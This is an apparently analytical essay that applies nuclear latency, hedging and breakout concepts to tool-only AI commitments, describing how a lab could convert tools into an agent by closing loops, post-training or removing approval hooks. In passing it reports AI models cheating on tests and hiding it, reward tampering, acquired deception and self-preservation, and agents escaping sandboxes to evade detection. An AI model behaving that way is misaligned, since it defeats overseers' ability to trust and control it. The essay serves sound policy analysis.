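# Latency and rapid breakout: holding every part of an autonomous AI agent while building only tools

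## Tool AI, autonomous agents and the promise to build only tools

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that answers queries or does bounded tasks and leaves people to choose and carry out any further actions. An autonomous agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out its own actions with little human direction. Some researchers want developers and states to build tools but not general-purpose autonomous agents. A tool-only commitment is a promise to do this, either made voluntarily by a company or imposed by law. Its weak point is that tools and agents share most of their parts. A party could keep the promise, gather the parts openly, and still be able to join them at short notice. In nuclear policy, such an ability is called latency, and keeping it on purpose is called hedging.

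Suppose a laboratory has promised to build only tools. It publishes a strong language model that answers questions and writes code on request. It sells other companies practice workspaces, such as mock offices and software projects with automatic marking, for training narrow systems. It maintains a free software package that connects a model to a browser, a file store and a command line, and that requires a person to approve each step. It also owns a very large cluster of AI chips, which it uses to answer customers' queries. An inspector would find no autonomous agent, and the laboratory would have kept its promise. But its engineers could train the model in the workspaces by reinforcing whatever behaviour scored well, remove the approval step from the software and set the resulting agent to work on a goal they chose. If they could do this in a few days rather than years, the promise would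 restrain the laboratory very little, because other parties would have little time to notice and object.

The laboratory is invented. No treaty commits anyone to build only tools, so the strategy is a hypothesis about commitments that may come later.

### What the laboratory owns

A *model* is a very large set of numbers, produced by training, that turns an input into an output. A language model turns text into a prediction of what comes next. On its own, it does nothing between queries.

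*Post-training* is any training that follows the main run. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An *environment* is the simulated or real workspace that provides the tasks and scores the attempts automatically. A typical one might contain a broken program and tests that check whether a repair works.

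A *scaffold*, or harness, is ordinary software around the model. It passes the model's output to a browser or a command line, feeds the results back to the model, stores notes, and prompts the model for its next output. *Compute* is processing power, which in practice means specialised chips in data centres. Training a large model takes a lot of it, and so does running many copies at once.

### Degrees of agency

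*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three pillars: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has this preference because it plays to win, while a classifier that only learns the probabilities in its data has none but would acquire one if its designers gave one class double weight. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

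Each pillar comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers of losing human control, so removing any one would deal with most of those dangers. On this account, the laboratory's model has high intelligence, few affordances, and whatever goal-directedness its post-training has given it. The scaffold would add affordances, and more post-training in the environments would add goal-directedness.

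*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the AI company Hugging Face, grades systems along the range from tool to agent by how much the model controls which steps a program takes.

| Level | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | The whole flow |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each path works |
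| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to go on | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | No fixed part |

Each level has a line of sample code. For a tool call, the line runs one function with inputs that the model picked. For a multi-step agent, it is a loop that executes the next step as long as the model outputs a signal to continue. The code differs only by a "while", but this doesn't show how long a real conversion takes, because the sample lines only illustrate who controls the program, and a weak model in a loop will still fail at long tasks.

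*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, sorts agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It describes one imaginary agent handling the same research request at different levels, with the same model, tools and workspace. When the user is an operator, they do the planning and call on the agent for search queries, summaries and code suggestions. When the user is a consultant, the agent draws up the plan and carries it out over a long stretch while the user comments. The agent is equally capable in both cases, but its developer has made a different design decision.

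The essay also separates autonomy from agency. A system that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. One that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

The same product can rank differently on these two scales. A coding assistant that writes and runs new code could be at the top of the scale in the table but count as barely autonomous in the Knight essay if it must consult its user before every action. A tool-only commitment would have to specify which property it limits and to what degree. A developer could stay just below any such limit, and if the limit concerned only the user's role, exceeding it might take little more than deleting a request for approval.

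### Who wants to build only tools

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and one of the founders of deep learning, has become a leading advocate of non-agentic AI. He argues that an agent trained to imitate people may pick up deception and self-preservation, and that one trained on rewards may find that the best strategy is to tamper with the reward. Nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals to rule out such behaviour. Bengio and colleagues therefore appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that developers should hold back because the harm could extend to human extinction and its likelihood is unknown.

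Their alternative, Scientist AI, would estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. It would have no lasting goals and would treat each query separately. They propose using it to help human scientists, check the actions that agents propose, and aid research on safer advanced AI. They admit that a bad actor could turn it into an agent, and they look to law and treaties as well as technical safeguards to prevent this.

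The non-profit LawZero continues the programme. Bengio launched it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes LawZero's formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for a non-agentic AI that monitors other models and blocks them when necessary. This use assumes that others will keep running agents. By November 2026 Bengio was also urging companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

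The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets a different limit. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised in March 2025), he wants governments to close the "gates" to AI that is smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose all at once. He wants AI to remain a tool that empowers people, and the essay's website describes hard global limits that would hold general capability at roughly the human level. These limits would still leave room for a very large AI industry, and humanity could decide to go further later, after strong safety guarantees and a worldwide discussion.

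Mitchell and colleagues ask only that developers avoid fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. They compared product claims, industry surveys, case studies and news reports with a list of values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that risk grows as users give up control. For instance, errors compound from step to step, and a malicious third party can hijack an agent and instruct it to leak confidential information. Some benefits grow too, since a more autonomous assistant needs less guidance. The paper classifies possible harms but doesn't measure how often they occur at each level of autonomy.

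The proposals only partly overlap. A strict promise to build only tools fits Bengio's design, but Mitchell and colleagues would apparently tolerate many multi-step agents. Even Bengio and colleagues allow that narrow agents, such as a system that drives a car, might be safe enough to run, so the promise here concerns *general* agents.

### The pull towards agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that tools will lose in competition with agents. Gwern says that an AI limited to computation in support of people will be less intelligent, less efficient and worth less money than one that acts by itself and learns by reinforcement. Gwern's reason is that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems. Even answering a hard question well involves choosing what to look up, what to try next and when to stop, and a system that waits for a person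 at each of these points loses time and feedback.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, long-standing critics of the race to build advanced AI, add that developers may get agents even if they don't want them. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book on the subject, they argue that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. One of their examples is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated to pass programming tests and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating, although nobody had asked it to do either. But that model's training rewarded success at tasks, so the example is better evidence about that kind of training than about a design like Scientist AI, which has no such reward to pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger point when they say that companies build agents deliberately because customers and investors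 want them.

Another argument does not depend on any assumption about training. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, describes a hypothetical owner who asks a tool for the best plan to reach some goal. The best plan uses the owner's resources well, and the AI itself is one of the most powerful of those resources, so the tool may recommend that the owner turn it into an agent.

Bengio and colleagues accept much of the economic case. They write that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems, and they see global coordination as the only way out. They disagree with Gwern mostly about whether rules could withstand that pressure. If agents are worth far more than tools, the option to build agents is valuable too, so even a party that has promised to build only tools, and fully intends to keep its word, has a reason to keep that option.

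Progress in tools would also make the option more valuable. One can accept that agents are useful and still think that most of their intelligence resides in a large predictive model trained on static data. *llms as a planning overhang*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from a similar thought and concludes that tool models will accelerate agents once agents arrive. A policy of promoting tools and banning agents would then let planning ability accumulate, and the post predicts that people will build agents anyway. It suggests the opposite policy, speeding up agents and slowing down tools, so that influential agents arrive while less planning ability has accumulated. That policy looks reckless if Bengio is right about agents. But the post could still be right about the accumulation, since the parties to a ten-year tool-only commitment would end it with better tools than they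 had at the start.

### The position in late 2026

According to Mitchell and colleagues, companies began marketing AI agents towards the end of 2024. By mid-2025, OpenAI, Google and the start-up Cognition all offered them. A commitment to build only tools would now require developers to give up products they already sell. No binding commitment of this kind exists, and the political debate is about other issues, mainly the pace of development and how capable the systems are.

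In the United States, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*) and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

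In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). At the end of November, he proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators inside the companies, and a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI. The speed limit might be a 60- to 90-day wait before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. He still regards a halt or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Critics in Common Dreams reply that the waiting periods are too short and that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a given model will become.

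Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October working paper in which more than two dozen researchers propose a pause of about ten years on training frontier models. Chip makers would switch to chips that can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. The pause would hinder post-training, but it would not by itself prevent anyone from running a finished model inside a scaffold. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists* reports that 400 scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of incidents, arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough. According to Nautilus, the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI by regulation.

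None of these proposals, as reported, depends on the difference between a tool and an agent, but one of their concerns also applies here. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei holds that an agreement with authoritarian governments must deal with secret non-compliance. The invented laboratory poses a different problem because it could do most of its preparation in public.

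From here on, "breakout" has only its arms-control sense, in which a party moves fast from what its commitment permits to what the commitment forbids. Much of the alarm in 2026 concerned another kind of breakout, in which an AI system gets out of its sandbox, the closed-off computer system where developers test it. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discusses agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection while doing so. Better sandboxes may well prevent such escapes, but they don't protect against a developer that decides to turn its tools into an agent.

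## What nuclear latency, hedging and breakout mean

Nuclear power stations and nuclear bombs use the same two materials, uranium and plutonium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, while bomb designers want around 90%. Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor is running, and a reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and separates out the plutonium. A country with an enrichment or reprocessing plant for its civilian industry therefore already has the hardest part of a weapons programme.

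The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in 1976 that many governments that had promised not to make bombs could come "within hours of a bomb" without plainly breaking the promise (*Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules*, reprinted in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009). Inspectors looked for diversion, meaning the removal of material from its declared civilian use. A government that openly stockpiled plutonium was not diverting it, so inspectors would have nothing to report.

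Wohlstetter compared such a government with the United States in the spring of 1947. American plutonium bombs were kits in crates, and someone had to glue the explosives together piece by piece. A skilled team would have needed several days to assemble one bomb, and the country had no skilled team. Everyone still regarded it as *the* nuclear power. Under the export rules of 1976, a state without weapons could legally get closer to exploding a plutonium bomb than the United States was in 1947.

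The ordinary steps of the nuclear fuel industry shortened the path to a weapon. To get plutonium out of spent fuel, a state needed heavy shielding, remote handling and a plant costing perhaps $75 million to $100 million. If it had fresh reactor fuel with plutonium mixed in, a laboratory costing about $235,000 could separate 5 kg of plutonium a day. If it had separated plutonium in storage, it could turn that into metal in no more than a week.

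Such a state could begin without planning a bomb and decide to build one later. Wohlstetter argued that once electricity customers had paid for the reactors and the separation plant, bomb material would cost almost nothing extra. The invented laboratory has the same advantage, since its customers pay for the chips and the training workspaces.

### What the treaty permits

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them and accept safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Levite and Dalton (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* that the treaty doesn't define "manufacture", and that inspectors verify only whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. A state may enrich uranium and separate plutonium as long as it declares the work, and it may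 stockpile material that could be used in a weapon. It may leave the treaty on national security grounds at 90 days' notice and keep what it has built.

According to Levite and Dalton, the negotiators believed that states would renounce the bomb only if they could keep a way back to it in an extreme emergency. The bargain assumed that weapon-grade material would remain hard to make and hard to conceal, and that states without weapons would mostly not stockpile it under a peaceful pretext. At a 2014 workshop in Washington, summarised in Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, one participant called this tolerance of latency essential to the treaty's entry into force. Governments negotiating a tool-only treaty might well want a similar bargain, and would then have to ask whether similar assumptions hold for AI.

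### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Pilat describes nuclear latency as having many or all of the technologies, facilities, materials and skills that a state needs to develop nuclear weapons, without full weaponisation. The workshop's participants recognised that a state's intentions cannot be inferred from latency alone. Levite and Dalton use the word more narrowly, for an *unintended* accumulation that is the by-product of a peaceful or other military programme in a state with no plan to create a weapons option. If the state later decides to keep the option, they no longer call its capacity latent. From here on, the word has Pilat's wider sense, because outsiders can observe a capacity more easily than a motive.

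Hedging is latency with a motive, in which a state develops the capabilities a weapon requires but chooses to go no further for the time being. In the 1960s, people feared that dozens of states would soon have the bomb. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite explained why this had not happened by arguing that many states had reversed their programmes, restrained them or hedged. One participant in Pilat's workshop suggested that a hedging state can be distinguished from a merely latent one because it also works on things with little civilian use, such as warhead design.

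*Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) places hedging beside three ways of actively pursuing a weapon. Shellenberger's *How Nations Go Nuclear* briefly defines all four. A hedger develops only the option to build a weapon. A sprinter builds one as fast as it can, a hider tries to build one before anyone finds out, and a state in "sheltered pursuit" tries to finish before a powerful patron abandons it.

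Narang's hedgers have different reasons for waiting. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Japan and Germany are "insurance hedgers", which worry that the United States might stop protecting them. Argentina and Brazil are "technical hedgers", which have pieces of the technology but no weapons. Sweden and Switzerland are "hard hedgers". The Arms Control Association's review of Narang's book, *Seeking the Bomb*, explains that a hard hedger lacks a domestic consensus for acquiring weapons, and quotes its position as "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never". Anyone trying to predict a breakout should therefore watch for a weakening alliance in the case of an insurance hedger and follow domestic politics in the case of a hard hedger.

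In IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017), Narang says that secrecy makes a weapons programme inefficient and gives other countries time to detect it. Iraq and Libya both tried to hide their programmes and failed, although North Korea succeeded. A hedger can avoid these problems by buying equipment and training engineers in public, provided it stops short of building the weapon. Some hedgers have still concealed part of their work.

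Threshold status is the most advanced form of hedging. Levite and Dalton define a threshold state as one that could acquire at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. They also require the state to intend to reach the threshold, to have a plan for converting its capabilities into weapons quickly, and to have some idea of how to use its position politically.

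Some states have gone further and made the cores and components of a weapon without assembling them. People in the field call this being a "screwdriver turn away". India and Pakistan were in this position in the 1990s, hours or days from a bomb. Levite and Dalton treat such a state as already past the threshold. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that could turn its tools into an autonomous agent within days would also be past the threshold, even if it had not yet broken its promise to build only tools.

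### How long enrichment takes

A state that breaks out hopes to finish a weapon before others can stop it, while one that sneaks out relies on a hidden parallel programme. Levite and Dalton expect a sneak-out to take longer, but they doubt anyone could estimate the difference rigorously.

Breakout time is the time from the first forbidden step to possession of the forbidden thing. In practice, analysts usually measure how long a state would need to make enough material for one first-generation bomb. The IAEA estimates that amount at 25 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium. Levite and Dalton say analysts focus on material because it is the critical bottleneck and because outsiders can observe and count it more easily than anything else in a weapons programme.

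For uranium, the calculation is short. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards. One machine separates the isotopes only slightly, so engineers connect many of them in cascades. They measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Suppose that a plant takes in *F* kilograms of feed and produces *P* kilograms of product and *T* kilograms of waste, called tails, and that *x* is the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Then:

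F = P + T

F·x(feed) = P·x(product) + T·x(tails)

SWU = P·V(product) + T·V(tails) − F·V(feed), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

To make 25 kg of uranium at 90% from natural uranium, with tails at 0.3%, a plant needs 25 × (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 5,460 kg of feed. The third equation then gives about 4,820 SWU. A plant that can do 5,000 SWU a year would take 50 weeks.

Starting with uranium that is already enriched saves most of this time.

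| Starting material | Amount needed for 25 kg at 90% | Work remaining | Share of the work already done | Time at 5,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,460 kg | 4,820 SWU | 0% | 50 weeks |
| 5% enriched | 520 kg | 1,080 SWU | 78% | 11 weeks |
| 20% enriched | 116 kg | 390 SWU | 92% | 4 weeks |
| 60% enriched | 38 kg | 100 SWU | 98% | 1 week |

More than three-quarters of the effort to enrich uranium from its natural 0.7% to 90% goes into reaching 5%, an ordinary grade of reactor fuel. This is because enrichment removes uranium-238. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of it for every atom of uranium-235, and uranium at 5% contains 19. By that point the plant has removed about 120 of the 140 and has far less material left to process.

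The figures are idealised. The rows for enriched material assume that the plant's leftovers have the same concentration of uranium-235 as natural uranium. An operator in a hurry would leave more uranium-235 in the leftovers to save enrichment work, and might lose days or weeks rearranging the cascades. These details don't change the pattern. Doubling the number of centrifuges halves the time, and starting with a large enough stock of uranium enriched to 5% cuts it by more than three-quarters with no extra centrifuges.

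### From material to weapon

At the end of those weeks the state has 25 kg of enriched uranium, still as a gas. Its engineers must turn this into metal, shape the metal into a core, and build a device around it that starts the chain reaction at the right moment. Levite and Dalton add that the state also needs a delivery vehicle, armed forces that can guard and operate the weapon, and a strategy for the whole enterprise. They consider the usual focus on material understandable but warn that it can be very misleading.

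A state can do much of this other work in advance. Wohlstetter observed that the nuclear cooperation agreements of his day did not prevent research on bomb design or tests of the non-nuclear parts, so a state could do both while its stock of material grew. The total time to a weapon therefore depends on how much the state has already prepared. Levite and Dalton imagine one threshold state with plenty of near-weapon-grade uranium but no finished warhead design, and another with missiles and a warhead design but too little uranium. The first could explode a crude device sooner, while the second could have a deliverable warhead soon after it got the material.

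It is also unclear which event should mark the point at which a state has acquired nuclear weapons. A rule based on test explosions would have counted India many years too early and missed South Africa. India exploded a device in 1974 but probably didn't start making weapons until the 1980s or early 1990s. South Africa prepared a test site in the Kalahari desert, came under pressure in 1977 after the United States and the Soviet Union discovered it, and then secretly acquired a handful of weapons. A rule based on having enough material for a bomb would have caught South Africa, but it would have counted India at least as early as the test rule, because India needed that much plutonium before it could explode its device. Such a rule can count a state that is still far from a usable weapon.

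Anyone timing a conversion from tool AI to an agent must likewise choose an endpoint, which could be when the agent first runs or when it can reliably complete long tasks.

### Japan

Japan has had the technology to reprocess plutonium since the 1970s, and Levite and Dalton think it could probably develop nuclear weapons within months. They find little public evidence of active plans for a weapons option, though the Japanese government is reviewing its long-standing principles against nuclear weapons. According to Wohlstetter, between mid-1968 and the spring of 1976 the United States exported 697 kg of highly enriched uranium and 104 kg of separated plutonium to Japan for research. The plutonium alone would be enough for 13 bombs by the IAEA's estimates. Japan now declares tens of tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France.

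Japan clearly has latency, but experts disagree about whether it is hedging. Narang says it is. A participant in Pilat's workshop held that Japan had never decided to develop weapons and had pursued the technology for industry and prestige. Japan's plants and plutonium are consistent with both accounts. Japan comes close to being a threshold state on timing, but it meets Levite and Dalton's full definition only if it has an intention and a plan as well as the means.

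A breakout time for a single bomb is also a poor guide to what Japan would need. Workshop participants discussed the importance to Japan of a secure second-strike capability against China, meaning weapons that would survive a Chinese attack and allow Japan to retaliate. Material for one bomb would not give Japan that capability.

### Iran

In a 2024 television interview that Levite and Dalton quote, Ali Akbar Salehi, the former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, compared the parts of a bomb to those of a car. He said Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, but that each served its own purpose. This is a hedger's basic defence, and the invented laboratory could offer it too.

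The United States and its partners designed the 2015 nuclear deal so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Iran agreed to enrich with no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, to keep enrichment at or below 3.67%, and to limit its stockpile to 300 kg of uranium gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium.

Estimates of the output of such a centrifuge vary, but 0.8 to 1 SWU a year is a reasonable range. By the equations above, Iran would have needed about 3,880 SWU if it had used the permitted stock and natural uranium for the rest. That would have taken 40 to 50 weeks of enrichment, plus any time spent rearranging the cascades. If Iran had held 755 kg of uranium at 3.67%, the same centrifuges would have needed only 13 to 17 weeks, so a limit on centrifuges alone would not have secured the one-year breakout time.

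The deal did not end Iran's latency, but Narang counted it a success because it had moved Iran "from a hiding strategy to a hedging strategy" (IndraStra, *Vipin Narang*, 2017).

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and started enriching to 60% in April 2021. It has significantly restricted inspectors since 2021, according to The Jerusalem Post. By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% and 8,599.6 kg at lower levels, according to an IAEA report cited in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The deal would have allowed about 203 kg in total. By the table's figures, the 60% stock alone would make almost 12 batches of 25 kg at 90%. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, estimates that it is enough for "several, perhaps a dozen devices" in Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran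 capable of producing several nuclear bombs*. Levite and Dalton see no plausible civilian purpose for so much near-weapon-grade material.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States hit three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and then withdrew its inspectors. In September it signed an agreement with Iran in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November. By then, inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had spared, as the IAEA (2025) told its board. The dates come from the agency's latest report, reproduced in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

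A second war began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). Inspectors reached the Bushehr power plant that month, but JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) notes that Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5%. As of 13 November, the agency could not verify the location or condition of Iran's enriched uranium. It therefore could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it, though this is not evidence of diversion.

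Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with any confidence, because the calculation depends on both the uranium stock and the number of working centrifuges. The IAEA is also increasingly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, whose precise location remains unconfirmed. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* that Iran notified the agency of the plant on 12 June 2025, a day before inspectors were due to visit. The bombing began on the day of the planned visit, and no inspector has ever been inside.

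The missing stock matters more than its weight suggests because it could greatly shorten the time a small hidden plant needs to make material for one bomb. A plant with a capacity of 500 SWU a year would need more than nine years starting from natural uranium, but about 11 weeks starting from 38 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. A stockpile that a state built up openly can thus make a later sneak-out practical, if the state can keep the material hidden from inspectors.

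### Intent, skill and disagreement over measurement

Technical capability has been a poor guide to which states get the bomb. Wohlstetter recalled that in 1960 the writer and scientist C. P. Snow expected that a dozen or more states would be able to acquire bombs in perhaps six years. In the 22 years after Britain's first test, only three more countries tested a nuclear explosive. The forecasters had assumed that countries able to build weapons would do so, roughly in order of technical competence. They overlooked the political will to build them, which alliances and security guarantees had weakened. Levite also attributes this restraint mostly to politics, specifically to a climate that the United States created.

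This is a serious objection to treating latency as a danger in itself, and Wohlstetter accepted much of it. But he argued that a country needs less will to build a bomb when it has already done most of the work for civilian reasons. A low rate of breakout among states that were years from a bomb may therefore be weak evidence about states that are weeks away.

Motives are also hard to read and may change. Iran denies seeking a weapon. Several participants in the 2014 workshop thought latency might satisfy Iran's interests, and one described latency as a compromise between a faction that wanted weapons and another that preferred the "Japan model". If so, the programme served people with different intentions, and a change in who held power could have turned a hedge into a breakout.

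Equipment lists leave out tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing something and cannot fully write down. In 1947, for example, the United States owned the components of its bomb kits but lacked people practised in assembling them. Pilat counts such knowledge as part of latency, and adds in his report that a state has to keep exercising skilled people and facilities and cannot simply mothball them. Levite and Dalton note that experts inside a programme may know every part of it and still underestimate how hard it is to combine the parts for the first time. Iraqi nuclear scientists apparently promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically feasible.

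Outside experts can also misjudge a foreign programme because most come from established nuclear powers and tend to rely on their own countries' experience, which may be decades old and reflect a different attitude to caution and reliability. Politicians may then exaggerate the result or play it down to suit other aims. Levite and Dalton conclude that practically any assessment of how close a state is to a weapon will be subjective, even if the assessors are well informed and act in good faith. The separative-work equations are precise, but they cover only enrichment, which is one part of the assessment.

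Speaking at a later workshop in Washington, Christopher Ford accepted that latency was real but called the concept "somewhat slippery" (Ford 2024, *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*). In 2014, some participants at Pilat's workshop had wanted a precise agreed definition, while others found a general one more useful. They also disagreed about whether companies could have latent capability. That question is more pressing for AI, because private companies own many of the strongest models and the chips that run them.

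## The parts of an autonomous agent and the steps that join them

An agent needs a capable model, environments to train it in, a scaffold, access to tools, compute, and people who can combine them. A company that sells only tools has an ordinary use for all of these. No tool-only rule exists yet, so the last column of the table is a judgement about what lawmakers would probably allow if they wanted to keep useful products on the market.

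| Part | Job in an agent | Use in a tool business | Under a tool-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model | Proposes each next step | Answering questions, drafting text and code | Permitted, unless the rule also caps capability |
| Environments with scoring | Give practice at long tasks | Testing products, training narrow systems | Testing permitted, general multi-step training doubtful |
| Scaffold | Returns results to the model and keeps the run going | Web search, file handling, saved conversations | Permitted if it stops for a person |
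| Tool access and permissions | Turn outputs into actions | Looking up facts, making approved edits | Permitted if narrow or subject to approval |
| Compute | Runs the model at every step and trains it | Serving customers | Permitted |
| Skilled staff | Train the model and fix failed runs | The same work on tools | Permitted |

The model is the hardest part of an agent to replace and the easiest to justify. Bengio and colleagues say that a language model trained only to reproduce human text is not goal-directed. But if a user writes a goal into its input, the output will resemble what a person with that goal would write, so even a model with no post-training can propose an agent's next step. Most companies also train their models to follow instructions and give answers that human raters like, which makes the models somewhat more goal-directed. A rule against all such training would ban today's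 chatbots as well as agents.

Environments are harder to classify. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 United Nations University report by Liu, includes the example of SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problem reports from twelve software projects. A company that sells a coding assistant needs tests like these to check whether its product works. The same tests can supply the reward in a training run. A rule could allow the testing and forbid the training, but the only difference is whether someone uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

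A scaffold works in a cycle. It assembles the model's input, shortening the history if it is too long. It picks out any tool requests from the model, checks them against the permission settings and carries out the ones that pass. Then it adds the results to the record and calls the model again. A chatbot that searches the web before answering already goes through most of this cycle. Scaffolds are also easy to get, since ten of the systems Liu compares have open-source licences.

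An agent needs a lot of compute because it calls the model after every action and sends the growing record each time. Manus, a company that runs agents, reported that its models took in roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each one they produced. A company with many customers would already own enough chips to run some agents.

Building a reliable agent still takes skill, because agents on long tasks forget what they were doing, repeat an action after an interruption or declare the job finished too early. Liu thinks the gap between the best agent products and typical ones comes mainly from the scaffold rather than the model. Developers working independently have arrived at similar remedies, many of which are in public code and engineering essays. The need for tacit knowledge may therefore slow a new agent programme less than it slowed bomb programmes, although a team that had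 never run a long task would still have things to learn.

A tool business's scaffold can also keep a record of every output, tool request and result, though the business may not have planned for this. Liu describes such records as useful for finding faults, for audits and, where users consent, for training. If the product asks for approval at each step, the records also show which proposed actions people accepted or refused, and a developer could use those decisions to train an agent.

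### Three kinds of conversion

A developer can close the loop in software, so that the result of each action goes back to the model and its next output determines the next action. The developer can also post-train the model on multi-step tasks, or widen the system's permissions by giving it more tools and credentials or removing points where it must wait for a person. Of these steps, only post-training changes the model's weights.

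Closing the loop can make a large difference by itself. Liu cites a demonstration in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, scored 48.1% on a set of short programming exercises when it answered once and 95.1% inside an iterative loop. But short exercises are a favourable case. On WebArena, a set of 812 longer tasks on realistic websites, the best agent built on GPT-4 completed 14.41%, while people completed 78.24%. Those models are years out of date, and Liu says planning and tool use improved sharply between 2024 and 2026. But the old results show that the value of a loop depends on what the model inside it can already do.

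Post-training supplies the missing ability. It uses the environments, the training chips and the most experienced staff to produce a new set of weights. It is probably the slowest of the three conversions, though how long it takes depends on the model the developer starts with.

Widening permissions may take no programming. Many scaffolds have hooks, which are short commands that run before or after each action. A company can use a hook to require two people's approval without changing the core software, and it can delete the hook just as easily. Every scaffold Liu reviewed limits the number of steps in a run, and the operator can raise the limit. Cline, an open-source coding assistant, has separate modes for planning and acting.

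The three conversions often go together. The hypothetical laboratory in the opening section post-trained its model and then removed the approval step. If the model had already been good at long tasks, the laboratory could have skipped the training, and an inspector who compared the weights before and after the conversion would have found them identical. Liu recommends that institutions evaluate the model and its scaffold as a pair, because the same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another. A certificate that a model is a tool would therefore not cover the scaffold.

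### A worked example: Scientist AI

Bengio's Scientist AI is a useful test because its designers tried hard to keep agency out. Its predictor, which estimates whether an answer is true, keeps no memory between queries. The designers chose this because an agent typically needs a lasting internal state to store its goals and its picture of its own situation.

In section 3.7.5 of their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that someone could deliberately turn their system into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query. Elsewhere, they describe a user who repeatedly asks what an agent would do to reach a goal and has a scaffold carry out the answers. They add that a user might do this by accident.

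Bengio put the same idea in terms of probabilities when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him in April 2026. One can ask the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to choose what to do. In symbols:

next action = the action *a* with the highest Q(G and S | h, do(a))

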